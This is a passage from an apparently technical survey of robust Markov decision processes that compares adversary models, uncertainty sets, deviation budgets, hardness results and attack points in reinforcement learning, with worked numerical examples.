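More careful learning does not help in the worst case. If the adversary chose the kernel by tossing a coin before each cycle, every policy would succeed half the time and average 2.37, however it used the past. Every policy must therefore average 2.37 or less against at least one sequence of kernels. The coin-tossing policy averages 2.37 against every sequence, so no policy has a better worst-case average. If the adversary can choose after seeing the agent's action, it can make every action fail, and no policy guarantees anything.

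| What the adversary may do | Toss a coin every cycle | Learn from the first cycle | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one kernel and keep it | 2.37 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Change kernels between cycles | 2.37 | 0.45 | 2.37 |
| Choose after seeing the action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary has the same two kernels available in every row, so the budget explains none of these differences.

They also persist when the agent is more patient. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) analyses a version in which the bad state has a reward of −1 and the agent maximises its average reward per step over an infinite horizon. Against a fixed kernel, the best stationary policy averages 0 and a learning policy averages 0.5. The learner can start with either action, since one bad cycle does not change the average over an infinite run.

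### When the robust Bellman equation overlooks learning

In the three-state example, the robust Bellman equation gives a value of 2.37 whether or not the kernel can change. It assigns one value to each state, regardless of what the agent learned before reaching it. Wang and colleagues determined when this omission matters by pairing stationary, Markov and history-dependent agents with the same three kinds of adversary and checking, for each pairing, whether the equation's solution always equals the best guarantee.

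For sa-rectangular sets, it does in all nine pairings. For s-rectangular sets in general, the answer can depend on whether the set is convex and whether the agent may randomise.

| Agent | History-dependent adversary | Markov adversary | Stationary adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-dependent | Correct | Can fail if the agent may not randomise | Can fail if the agent may not randomise or the set is not convex |
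| Markov | Correct | Correct | Can fail if the agent may not randomise or the set is not convex |
| Stationary | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Two facts explain most of the table. The equation's solution is never higher than the value the agent can guarantee, and it equals that value when both sides have the same kind of information. If the adversary has more information than the agent, the agent can guarantee no more than it could with equal information. By the first fact, it can also guarantee no less than the solution, so the solution is still correct. The solution can be wrong only when the agent has more information than the adversary, and then it errs on the safe side by being too low.

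As Wang and colleagues see it, these failures occur when the agent can profit from learning about the adversary. The learning may require no memory beyond a clock. In one of their examples, the agent starts in state I and wants to reach state B, where it earns 0.6 per step forever. State C is a dead end with no reward, and the discount factor is 0.8. The adversary has two kernels:

| Action in state I | First kernel | Second kernel |
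|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | Stay in I | B or C, equally likely |
| Action 2 | I or B, equally likely | I or C, equally likely |

The Bellman equation gives a value of 1 for state I, and the best stationary policy achieves it by taking action 1 three quarters of the time. But an agent that takes action 1 at the first step, action 2 at the second, and then returns to the stationary policy is guaranteed 1.2 against a fixed kernel. The second kernel would have moved the agent out of I at the first step, so if the agent is still there, it must be facing the first kernel, and action 2 is the right choice.

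The adversary's memory can also matter. Wang and colleagues extend the three-state problem, with a reward of −1 in the bad state, by sending the agent at random through one of two otherwise identical extra states before it begins. An agent that may not randomise can use this in place of a coin flip, always taking action 1 if it came through one state and always taking action 2 if it came through the other. A Markov adversary sees only the current state and the time, so it cannot tell which extra state the agent came through, and the expected return is 0. An adversary that remembers the extra state can make every action fail. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is then −3.84, which is also the value the Bellman equation gives.

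The same distinction applies to adversaries that falsify the agent's observations. In an example from *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026), three probabilities describe a Markov adversary completely, one for each state in which it may falsify the observation. A history-dependent adversary can base each report on all past states, actions and observations.

Wang and colleagues propose an explore-then-exploit policy for an agent that faces a fixed but unknown kernel. The agent spends $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ steps trying out actions and recording where they lead. It then estimates the kernel from these records and follows the ordinary optimal policy for the estimate. The loss per step relative to the best history-dependent policy (the difference in return multiplied by $1-\gamma$) tends to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

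The proof assumes that under every kernel in the set, the agent can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time. This rules out dead ends such as state C, where a single experiment can be irreversible. The result also concerns discount factors extremely close to 1. If we apply the paper's formula to a problem with three states, two actions and at most two steps between any two states, the policy needs 1,536 exploratory steps to collect even one sample for each state and action, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.9999996. Because the policy stops learning after the exploration phase, a later change in the kernel can hurt it just as the switch hurt the learner in the three-state example.

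### Adversaries that see the current state

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément defines three models in which the adversary picks a new kernel from the same set $\mathcal{P}$ at every step. In all three, it remembers all past states and actions. In Model 1, the adversary chooses after seeing the current state and the agent's action. In Model 2, it sees the state but must choose before the agent acts. In Model 3, it must choose before it sees the current state.

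Under Model 2, links between states have no effect. Once the adversary knows that the robot is on the slope, it can choose the kernel that is worst there, even if that kernel would help the robot on the flat, because it can choose again when the robot reaches the flat. Only the options that $\mathcal{P}$ contains for each state separately matter, so the problem is the same as for the s-rectangular extension. Under Model 1, links between actions have no effect either, and the problem is the same as for the sa-rectangular extension.

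The earlier example, in which two states share one parameter $p$, isolates the effect of what the adversary sees. The discount factor is 0, so only one step counts and the adversary has no chance to change $p$ over time. The agent can guarantee 0.25 if the adversary must set $p$ before seeing the starting state, but only 0 if the adversary sees that state first, the same as if each state had its own $p$.

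Grand-Clément also proves that if the agent's policy is stationary, the worst history-dependent adversary in either model does exactly as much damage as the worst fixed kernel in the corresponding extension. This is because the adversary then faces an ordinary decision process, as it did with a fixed kernel. In both models, the agent also has a stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state.

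This strengthens the argument of Nilim and El Ghaoui, who replaced a fixed kernel with a changing one to get an easier problem and a safe bound. Their bound is exact for sa-rectangular sets in the discounted infinite-horizon problem. It is also exact for convex s-rectangular sets under Model 2, but without convexity it can be too low, as in the two-kernel example.

Which adversary is realistic depends on why the model is wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend a stationary adversary when the real system is itself a Markov decision process whose probabilities differ from the simulator's. A Markov adversary suits a shop whose distribution of demand changes from day to day. A history-dependent adversary is appropriate when the agent's description of the state leaves out part of the real system. Their example is a bidding agent for online advertisements that trains in auctions where the winner pays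 the second-highest bid, then has to work in auctions where winners pay their own bids. Its competitors may react to its past bids, so the same bid in the same apparent state can have different results. Modelling how each competitor learns may be too complicated, but a history-dependent adversary can cover such reactions if the uncertainty set is large enough, and the Bellman equation still works.

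### Adversaries that must guess the current state

In Model 3, a link can still restrain the adversary, but only to the extent that the adversary is unsure where the agent is. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and a single action, and the agent earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. The adversary chooses a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and from either state the agent goes to $s_0$ with probability $\lambda$ and to $s_1$ otherwise. The set is linked because the same $\lambda$ applies in both states.

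The agent starts in $s_0$. If the adversary alternates between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$, it moves the agent to the other state at every step, and the return is 0. It never needs to look, since each move is certain and it always knows where the agent is. With a fixed $\lambda$, the agent stays put with probability $\lambda$ at the first step and $\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2$ at every later one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is

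$$\lambda+9\bigl[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\bigr],$$

which has its minimum of about 4.99 at $\lambda=17/36$. The highest possible return is 10, so the worst fixed kernel still leaves the agent almost half of it, while an adversary that alternates leaves nothing.

We can also vary the budget in this example by restricting $\lambda$ to a range around 1/2.

| Range of $\lambda$ | Fixed $\lambda$ | Changing $\lambda$, current state unseen | Changing $\lambda$, current state seen |
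|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 4.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 4.99 | 3.63 | 2.50 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4.99 | 4.72 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 only | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

A wider range hardly helps the fixed adversary, whose best choice is close to 1/2 anyway, but it greatly helps an adversary that can change $\lambda$. With a range of 0.25 to 0.75, the adversary's moves are no longer certain, so it loses track of the agent unless it sees the current state. Seeing the state lowers the return from 3.63 to 2.50. With a range of 0.4 to 0.6, all three adversaries do similar damage. Here the form of the adversary therefore matters much more when the budget is large.

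To find the worst case for a fixed policy $\pi$ in Model 3, we have to keep track of the adversary's belief $b$, the probability that it assigns to each current state. The agent's worst-case value then satisfies

$$w(b)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_s b(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Bigl[\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,w\bigl(P(\cdot|s,a)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The last term contains $P(\cdot|s,a)$ because the adversary learns the old state and action before its next choice, and these determine its new belief. The equation's operator is a contraction, like the ordinary Bellman operator, so the equation has exactly one solution. But there are infinitely many beliefs, so a computer can't store a separate value for each.

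The adversary's knowledge also affects how the agent should behave. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent starts in $s_0$ or $s_1$ with equal probability and earns a reward of 1 if it gets from $s_0$ to a goal. Under the first kernel, action 1 succeeds in $s_0$, and an agent in $s_1$ falls into a dead end. Under the second, action 2 succeeds in $s_0$, and an agent in $s_1$ moves to $s_0$. Because the adversary does not know the starting state, choosing the second kernel may give the agent another try. An agent that starts in $s_0$ should therefore choose action 1 with probability 5/8. If the agent reaches $s_0$ one step later, the adversary knows its state, and the agent should choose each action with probability 1/2. With a discount factor of 1/2, this policy guarantees 0.3125. A stationary policy, which must use the same probabilities at both steps, guarantees at most 0.3.

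### Adversaries that can change only slowly

A robot's mass may drift as parts wear, but it does not jump back and forth at every step. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, model such cases by letting a vector $\psi$ of physical parameters determine the transition kernel and limiting its change per step:

$$\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L.$$

With $L=0$, the adversary is fixed, and with a large enough $L$ it can change as it likes.

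A speed limit restrains the adversary only if the set is linked. For an sa-rectangular set, the worst adversary for a stationary policy is a fixed kernel, which satisfies any speed limit if the adversary may start with it. In a linked set, the adversary may need to change parameters quickly to do the most damage. Suppose that $\lambda$ in the alternating example can change by at most $L$ per step and that the adversary does not see the current state. Its best long-run strategy is to alternate between $\tfrac12-\tfrac{L}{2}$ and $\tfrac12+\tfrac{L}{2}$, which gives the agent an average reward of $(1-L^2)/2$ per step. This average is 0 when $L=1$ and 0.495 when $L=0.1$, while the agent gets 0.5 under the worst fixed $\lambda$.

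If the agent can observe $\psi$, Zouitine and colleagues can treat the state and $\psi$ together as one larger state. The adversary's action is then the next change in $\psi$, and the corresponding Bellman equation is again a contraction. If $\psi$ is hidden, a stationary optimal policy may not exist. For this case they prove that the worst-case objective changes by at most

$$t\left(\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}L_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}L_r\right)$$

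over $t$ steps, where $L_P$ and $L_r$ limit how much the transition probabilities and the rewards change per step. This bound is very loose for patient agents. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100, and the factor in front of $L_P$ is 9,900. The bound is therefore empty once the probabilities have drifted by a total of about 0.01. It also limits only how fast the worst case changes, and gives no minimum return.

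Zouitine and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters scaled to run from 0 to 1. They trained some agents with M2TD3, an existing method whose adversary can pick new parameters freely at every step, and others with a version that limits the change to 0.001 per step, so a parameter needs 1,000 steps to cross its range. Of the three slow-adversary variants, one agent saw only the robot's state, one also saw the previous state and action, and one saw the true parameters. For comparison, they also used ordinary training without an adversary and domain randomisation, which trains the agent on randomly drawn parameters.

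The researchers then trained a new slow adversary against each finished agent. They also ran every agent on a grid of 1,000 fixed parameter combinations. The scores below are averages over the five robots, scaled so that ordinary training is 0 and M2TD3 is 1.

| Training method | Slow adversary | Worst fixed parameters | Average over fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
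| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3, free adversary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M2TD3, free adversary, agent sees parameters | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Slow adversary, agent sees state only | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Slow adversary, agent also sees previous step | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Slow adversary, agent sees parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

Limiting the adversary's speed during training nearly tripled the score against a slow adversary, even though the range of parameters stayed the same. But at the worst fixed parameters, the best agent trained against a slow adversary only equals M2TD3. Among agents that see the parameters, those trained against an adversary with no speed limit score higher there, at 1.31 compared with 0.39 for those trained against a slow one. These scores vary widely between training runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

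The first and last columns of scores are also very similar. An adversary that could start with any parameters could choose the worst ones and keep them, so agents should score no better against it than under the worst fixed parameters. The similarity suggests that the slow adversary could barely change an episode's starting parameters, and that the test against it mainly measured average performance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a freely changing adversary makes agents too cautious for typical conditions, but weak evidence that a slow one gives better protection in bad conditions.

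Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, apply a speed limit to an adversary that disturbs the agent's observations or actions. Their motivating example is wind, which rarely blows hard from one direction at one moment and hard from the opposite direction at the next. The disturbance $p_t$ has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon.$$

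The first is the usual budget, and the second, $\bar\epsilon$, is the speed limit, which they usually set to $\epsilon/5$. A speed limit of $2\epsilon$ or more has no effect, because two disturbances within the budget can never be more than $2\epsilon$ apart.

Their training method, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of agents and adversaries. In each round, it trains a new agent against a mixture of the existing adversaries and a new adversary against a mixture of the existing agents. Liang and colleagues tested the resulting agents on five simulated robots by training new adversaries against them. When a speed-limited adversary disturbed the observations, GRAD's average performance was 45% higher than the strongest competing method's. When the adversary disturbed the actions of a simulated humanoid, GRAD's lead was 40% with the speed limit and 17% without it.

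The speed limit alone cannot explain the 45% lead, because one of the competing methods also trained against speed-limited adversaries. Some of the lead probably comes from training against a collection of adversaries. The proof that GRAD approaches an equilibrium applies only to problems with a finite horizon and a fixed number of discrete actions, so it does not cover these robots, which have continuous controls.

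*TCRL* (2026) extends the approach to agents that must also keep some cost, such as a measure of danger, below a limit. It replaces the constant $\bar\epsilon$ with a limit $\bar\epsilon_t$ that adapts from step to step.

Liang and colleagues attacked an agent trained with WocaR-PPO, an earlier robust method, under various speed limits. The attacks did the most damage at a tight limit of 0.02 and less as the limit was relaxed. A looser limit still allows every slow attack, so by the containment argument the learned adversaries must have missed the most damaging attacks available under the looser limits. Liang and colleagues suggest that a tight limit makes good attacks easier to find because there are fewer attacks to search through. The agent's better scores under the looser limits therefore reflect weaker attackers and overstate its robustness.

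## Restricting the adversary to realistic changes

A limit on how fast the adversary can change the system keeps the agent from preparing for sudden jumps that a real system would never make. Rectangular sets can also make the agent prepare for unrealistic conditions at a single moment, because they include kernels in which every transition is wrong by the largest permitted amount at once, even if no real system could combine so many errors.

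*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with geometry. If we limit the total error over all transitions, the possible kernels form a ball around the nominal model, and the rectangular extension is like a cube that encloses the ball. The ball fills 79% of the cube in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. Most of the rest of the cube lies towards the corners, where many errors are large at once, which Kumar and colleagues consider very unlikely.

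The adversary needs only one damaging kernel, however small the region around it, so volume alone does not make a policy cautious. How much more cautious the cube makes a policy than the ball does depends on how much lower the return is at the cube's corners than on the ball. In 100 dimensions, a corner is ten times as far from the nominal model as the surface of the ball, so the loss there can be much larger. But if the return depends on only one of the 100 errors, the ball and the cube allow the same loss. A useful restriction has to remove kernels that are both unrealistic and damaging, and leave a problem that a computer can solve.

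### Shared factors

A patient's genetics can affect the course of a disease at every stage, so a model that is wrong about one stage is probably wrong about the others in a related way. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, represent such relations by building every transition from the same $r$ factors:

$$P(s'|s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s').$$

Each factor $w_i$ is a probability distribution over next states, and the weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known, non-negative and sum to 1. The adversary picks each $w_i$ independently from a set $\mathcal{W}_i$, and the resulting uncertainty set is called r-rectangular. With a single factor, every action in every state has the same distribution of next states. With one factor for each state-action pair, the model can represent any sa-rectangular set. If the choice of one factor could depend on the others, the model could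 represent any uncertainty set, and the general hardness result would apply.

The problem is easy to solve when the reward depends only on the current state and action. The adversary then affects the return only through the value of the next state, which is the same wherever the agent came from. One version of each factor is therefore worst for all states and actions together:

$$\beta_i=\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}_i}\sum_{s'}w(s')\,v(s'),\qquad v(s)=\max_a\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_i u_i(s,a)\,\beta_i\Bigr].$$

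An algorithm that alternates between these two steps converges to the best guarantee, and the agent never needs to randomise.

The factor model excludes unrealistic kernels, but the same equations show that this does not improve the guarantee. In the sa-rectangular extension, the adversary may use a different version of factor $i$ for each state and action, but it gains nothing by doing so because $\beta_i$ is the same for all of them. Every stationary policy therefore has the same worst case over the factor set as over the extension. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* extends this conclusion to models in which the weights may also vary, or in which only some of the states share factors, although some of these models are equivalent to the s-rectangular extension instead.

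Goyal and Grand-Clement nevertheless found their model less conservative than an s-rectangular one. In their medical example, a doctor chooses among three drug doses for a patient who is either in one of five health states or dead. They scaled the returns so that the ordinary optimal policy has a return of 100 under the nominal model, and let individual probabilities be wrong by up to 0.09.

| | Factor set | s-rectangular set |
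|---|---|---|
| Worst case of the ordinary policy | 35.63 | 31.51 |
| Worst case of the robust policy | 36.56 | 38.69 |
| Robust policy under the nominal model | 92.92 | 89.56 |
| Robust policy, average over random kernels | 73.77 | 64.94 |

By the containment argument, the second row shows that the s-rectangular set does not contain the factor set. The two sets also limit error differently. The s-rectangular set limits the total error over all three doses, so the adversary can concentrate it on the one dose that a deterministic policy uses, where the permitted error is then $\sqrt3$ times the limit in the factor set. The policy for the factor set does better on average, but it would have done just as well if Goyal and Grand-Clement had computed it from the rectangular extension of that set. The experiment therefore supports choosing a less damaging set, but provides little evidence about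 the value of shared factors.

Shared factors can improve the guarantee when the reward depends on the next state, because the worst version of a factor may then differ between states. The hedge in the earlier shared-parameter example relied on such a difference. In an ordinary decision process, we could replace such a reward with its average over next states, but here that average depends on the adversary's choice.

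The improvement comes at a high computational price. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes dated November 2026, Grand-Clément proves that evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard even with a single factor. He credits ChatGPT with finding the proof, which uses a network of points, some of them joined by lines. The agent jumps from point to point, and the adversary chooses one probability distribution $p$ that governs every jump. A jump earns 0 if it follows a line and 1 if it does not, which includes landing on the same point again. With a discount factor of 1/2 and no reward for the first move onto the network, the return is

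$$R=1-\sum_{i,j\ \text{joined}}p_i\,p_j.$$

A theorem of Motzkin and Straus shows that the adversary does best by spreading $p$ evenly over the largest group of points that are all joined to one another. If that group has $m$ points, a jump lands on the same point with probability $1/m$, which is also the worst-case return. Computing this return therefore also gives the size of the largest group, which is NP-hard to find. In the rectangular extension, the adversary can send the agent back and forth along one line forever, which lowers the return to 0, so the shared factor does protect the agent here.

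Such rewards can also make learning worthwhile, even though the set is convex. In another of Grand-Clément's one-factor examples, with a discount factor of 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees −3.33, while a policy that observes one transition and then acts on the expectation that later ones will be similar guarantees −2.66.

### A limited number of deviations

Another restriction limits how often the adversary can intervene. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model of Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu, the system normally follows a nominal kernel $\hat P$. The adversary may replace the current transition with one from a rectangular set, but at most $k$ times in a run, which rules out runs in which it changes every transition.

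To solve the problem, Grand-Clément adds the number of deviations used so far, $j$, to the state. For $j<k$, the value satisfies

$$V_j(s)=\max_a\min\Bigl\{\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V_j(s')\bigr],\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}P(s')\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V_{j+1}(s')\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The first term is the value if the adversary does not deviate at this step, and the second is the value if it uses one of its deviations. Once $j=k$, only the first term remains, and the agent faces an ordinary decision process. The calculation is a robust Bellman equation with $k+1$ copies of each state, so it stays manageable unless $k$ is very large. It does not require a convex set, because the adversary chooses after seeing the agent's action.

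An invented example shows the effect of $k$. At each step, an agent with discount factor 0.9 chooses between a safe job, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky job, which gives a reward of 1 under the nominal kernel but $-1$ if the adversary deviates.

| Deviations left | Best job | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Risky | 10 |
| 1 | Risky | 8 |
| 2 | Risky | 6.2 |
| 3 or more | Safe | 5 |

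With one deviation left, for example, the adversary uses it immediately, and the agent gets $-1+0.9\times10=8$. With three left, the risky job guarantees only $-1+0.9\times6.2=4.58$, so the safe job is better. The adversary has the same form in every row, and only its budget determines which policy is best.

In general, the best action depends on $j$, so the agent must know how many deviations have already occurred. Grand-Clément calls this a significant departure from the usual model, where an agent sees only states and its own actions. A failure of the risky job would reveal a deviation if the job never failed under the nominal kernel, but not if it sometimes failed by chance. The example avoids this difficulty because, when the adversary can deviate at most twice, the agent takes the risky job whatever it has seen.

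The restriction suits rare shocks, such as a power cut, much better than errors in the nominal model. If an engineer has underestimated a machine's failure rate, the true probability differs from the nominal one every time the agent uses the machine. The number of deviations soon exceeds any small $k$, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Mannor and his coauthors later generalised the idea to k-rectangular sets, for problems with a finite horizon in which the agent visits each state at most once. The transition probabilities the agent has learned in some states may limit which ones are still possible in the remaining states. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, there are at most $k$ different sets of remaining possibilities. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because the transition probabilities in one state never limit those in another. A budget of $K$ deviations needs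 at most $K+1$ sets, one for each number of deviations still available.

The agent can solve the problem by treating the current set of possibilities as part of the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most $k$. But $k$ can be very large or infinite. If two states share a parameter that is either 0 or 1, three sets are enough: $\{0, 1\}$, $\{0\}$ and $\{1\}$. If the parameter can take any value between 0 and 1, each value leaves a different set, so no finite $k$ is enough. The method also requires the agent to observe, after each step, the probabilities the adversary chose, and Grand-Clément considers it unclear how to extend the method to infinite horizons.

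### Linked norm balls

A deviation budget counts errors, while a norm ball limits their combined size. Kumar and colleagues study the set of kernels with

$$\|P-\hat P\|_p\le\beta,$$

where the norm covers all states and actions together, so that they share the budget $\beta$.

They simplify the problem by splitting the adversary's decision in two. The adversary first divides the budget among the state-action pairs, giving each pair a radius $b(s,a)$. Once it has done so, it faces an ordinary sa-rectangular set. The linked ball is the union of all these rectangular sets. In each of them, the worst kernel shifts the next-state probabilities in the same direction $k$ everywhere, because the reward does not depend on the next state and every transition leads to the same values. This gives the dual formula

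$$\min_P R(\pi,P)=R(\pi,\hat P)-\gamma\max_{b,k}\frac{\langle k,v\rangle\,\langle d,b\rangle}{1+\gamma\langle k,v_b\rangle}.$$

The brackets mean that we multiply matching entries and add the results. The term $\langle k,v\rangle$ is the loss of value from a shift in direction $k$, and $\langle d,b\rangle$ weights each radius by $d$, the discounted number of times the agent uses that state-action pair. The denominator corrects for how the shift changes where the agent goes. In it, $v_b$ is the discounted total of the radii that the agent meets from each state. All these quantities come from the nominal model.

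The formula shows that the link helps when the agent spreads its time over many state-action pairs. For a small radius, the denominator is close to 1, so the adversary uses its budget where the agent goes most often. If the agent divides its time equally among 100 pairs and $p=2$, the loss is a tenth of the loss in the rectangular extension, where every pair has the full radius. If the agent spends nearly all its time on one pair, the link makes almost no difference.

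The formula assumes that no kernel in the ball has negative probabilities. This assumption fails when some transitions are impossible under the nominal model, unless the adversary must keep their probabilities at zero.

According to Kumar and colleagues, the general hardness result does not apply to these balls. The proof requires uncertainty sets with many separate linear constraints, and a norm ball has only one limit on its size. This does not guarantee a fast algorithm, because the adversary must still choose $b$ and $k$ together, which is a difficult maximisation. Kumar and colleagues call the problem only "potentially tractable", though their evaluation algorithms did significantly better than brute-force search in experiments.

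### Finding the best policy by gradient descent

Even a fast way to evaluate policies would not be enough to find the best one. Kumar and colleagues suggest combining their evaluation method with projected subgradient descent, and cite an earlier proof that this descent method succeeds for every uncertainty set. Kitamura and colleagues' two-kernel counterexample refutes that proof.

Their hardness result, published in April 2026, also applies to rough approximations. With costs between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, total discounted costs lie between 0 and 10, and finding a policy within 3.6 of the best is NP-hard for finite lists of kernels.

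Rectangular kernels do not remove the difficulty if the costs are linked. Kitamura and colleagues prove a similar result for a finite sa-rectangular set of kernels combined with a list of possible cost functions. This case matters for agents with several safety limits, since even deciding whether any policy satisfies them all can be NP-hard.

Gradient descent gets stuck when several kernels are equally bad for the current policy and call for conflicting changes to it. Kitamura and colleagues identify two conditions that prevent this:

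- Each policy has only one worst-case kernel.
- One of the policy's worst-case kernels makes every action in every state at least as costly as the others do.

Under either condition, gradient descent approaches the best guarantee if the agent has some chance of starting in each state. The second condition holds for sa-rectangular and r-rectangular sets. For a convex set, linked or not, an engineer can enforce the first condition by penalizing the adversary heavily enough for moving away from the nominal kernel, but this changes the problem because the adversary may then avoid the most damaging kernels. The proven limit on the number of steps contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{18}$ for a discount factor of 0.9, so it does not show that the method is fast.

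### Sets built from data

So far, the engineer has had to know which changes are realistic. Past observations can supply some of this knowledge. As explained earlier, a guarantee over a 95% confidence set holds with probability at least 95%. More generally, let $D$ be the data, $\mathcal{P}(D)$ an uncertainty set computed from them, $\pi_D$ the policy with the best worst case over that set, and $G(D)$ its guarantee. If $P^*$ is the true kernel, then

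$$\Pr\bigl[R(\pi_D,P^*)\ge G(D)\bigr]\ \ge\ \Pr\bigl[P^*\in\mathcal{P}(D)\bigr].$$

This inequality holds even though the same data determined both the set and the policy, because a set that contains the true kernel gives a valid bound for every policy at once. It also holds for any form of set. The bound can hold even when the true kernel is outside the set, since the policy may still earn more than $G(D)$ under that kernel. A set that contains the true kernel 95% of the time can therefore give a bound that holds much more than 95% of the time, which is another source of caution.

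Sets with the same 95% coverage can give very different guarantees. Suppose the kernel depends on 100 numbers, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A box that limits each error separately must allow errors of up to 3.47 in either direction to contain all the true values 95% of the time. A ball that limits the combined error needs a radius of 11.15. If the return falls in proportion to the errors, the worst-case losses are as follows.

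| Set with 95% coverage | Return depends equally on all errors | Return depends on one error |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 347 | 3.5 |
| Ball | 112 | 11.2 |

Because the data fix the coverage, the choice of form also determines the budget. As a result, the linked set is less cautious than the other form when many errors matter and more cautious when only one does.

The engineer must also choose how to measure the distance between the true transition probabilities and the estimated ones. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. If a state-action pair has $S$ possible next states and the data contain $N$ observations of it, the expected error in this distance is at most

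$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{S-1}{N}}.$$

With 101 possible next states, the expected error is at most 0.1 after 2,500 observations of each state-action pair and at most 0.05 after 10,000. The uncertainty set needs a radius somewhat larger than the expected error to contain the true transition kernel with high probability.

Total variation treats a robot slipping by a centimetre the same as one jumping across the room if both are equally likely. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far the probability moves, so it can allow frequent small slips while limiting long jumps. This restricts the adversary to realistic changes only if the distances between states reflect what can happen physically.

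Grand-Clément describes a different use of Wasserstein distance, in which the estimate is a list of sampled kernels and the system draws a new kernel at every step. The adversary may move the samples by a limited average distance $\alpha$. Only the average kernel affects the expected return, and it cannot move by more than $\alpha$, by the triangle inequality. The adversary can reach any average within $\alpha$ by making the same change to every sample, as long as no probability becomes negative. In that case, the set of averages it can reach is an ordinary norm ball around the average of the original samples.

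Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure, compares probabilities by their ratios:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat P)=\sum_{s'}P(s')\log\frac{P(s')}{\hat P(s')}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \hat P)$ is infinite if $P$ allows a transition to which $\hat P$ gives probability zero, so an adversary restricted to a Kullback-Leibler ball around $\hat P$ can never introduce such a transition. This is useful when the engineer knows that some transitions are impossible. But a transition may be missing from the data only because it is rare. A transition with a true probability of 1% will be absent from 100 observations about 37% of the time. An estimate based on observed frequencies then gives it probability zero, and no ball of finite radius around that estimate contains the true kernel.

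## Which part of the system the adversary may alter

Most of the adversaries so far change the transition kernel. But a sensor can give the agent a wrong reading while the machine behaves as modelled, and a motor can fail to carry out the agent's command. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each step of the decision process into four events: the system enters a state, the agent receives an observation of it, the system receives the agent's action, and the agent receives a reward. Errors in the kernel affect the first event, but an attacker can tamper with any of the four, within a set of permitted changes.

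| Point of attack | What the adversary changes | What the agent still knows | Failures it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition kernel | Where the system goes next | The true state | Wrong mass or friction, worn parts |
| Actions | Which action takes effect | The true state and the action it intended | Sudden pushes, weak motors |
| Observations | What the agent sees | Its own past actions, and observations that may be false | Sensor drift, altered road signs |
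| Rewards | What the agent is paid, or told it is paid | The true state and its own action | Falling prices, tampered feedback |

### The transition kernel

An agent that faces a kernel adversary always knows the current state, so it can adjust its actions after a bad transition. The uncertainty set from the earlier sections is the formal model of this adversary.

The state attacks of McMahan and colleagues are a special case. When the system is about to enter state $u$, the attacker may move it to another state in a permitted set $B(u)$. If $w_u(s')$ is the probability that the attacker moves it to $s'$, the kernel becomes

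$$P'(s'|s,a)=\sum_u P(u|s,a)\,w_u(s').$$

This is the factor model of Goyal and Grand-Clement, with one factor for each state. The attacker's choices are linked because the same $w_u$ applies whichever state the system came from. But as we saw, these links do not improve the guarantee when the reward depends only on the current state and action.

### Replaced actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, study two ways of corrupting an action. In one, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$. They compare this to someone suddenly pushing a robot.

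We can work out which kernels this adversary can imitate. Let $\kappa(b|s)$ be the probability that it picks action $b$ in state $s$. An agent that chooses action $a$ then reaches $s'$ with probability

$$P'(s'|s,a)=(1-\alpha)P(s'|s,a)+\alpha\sum_b\kappa(b|s)P(s'|s,b).$$

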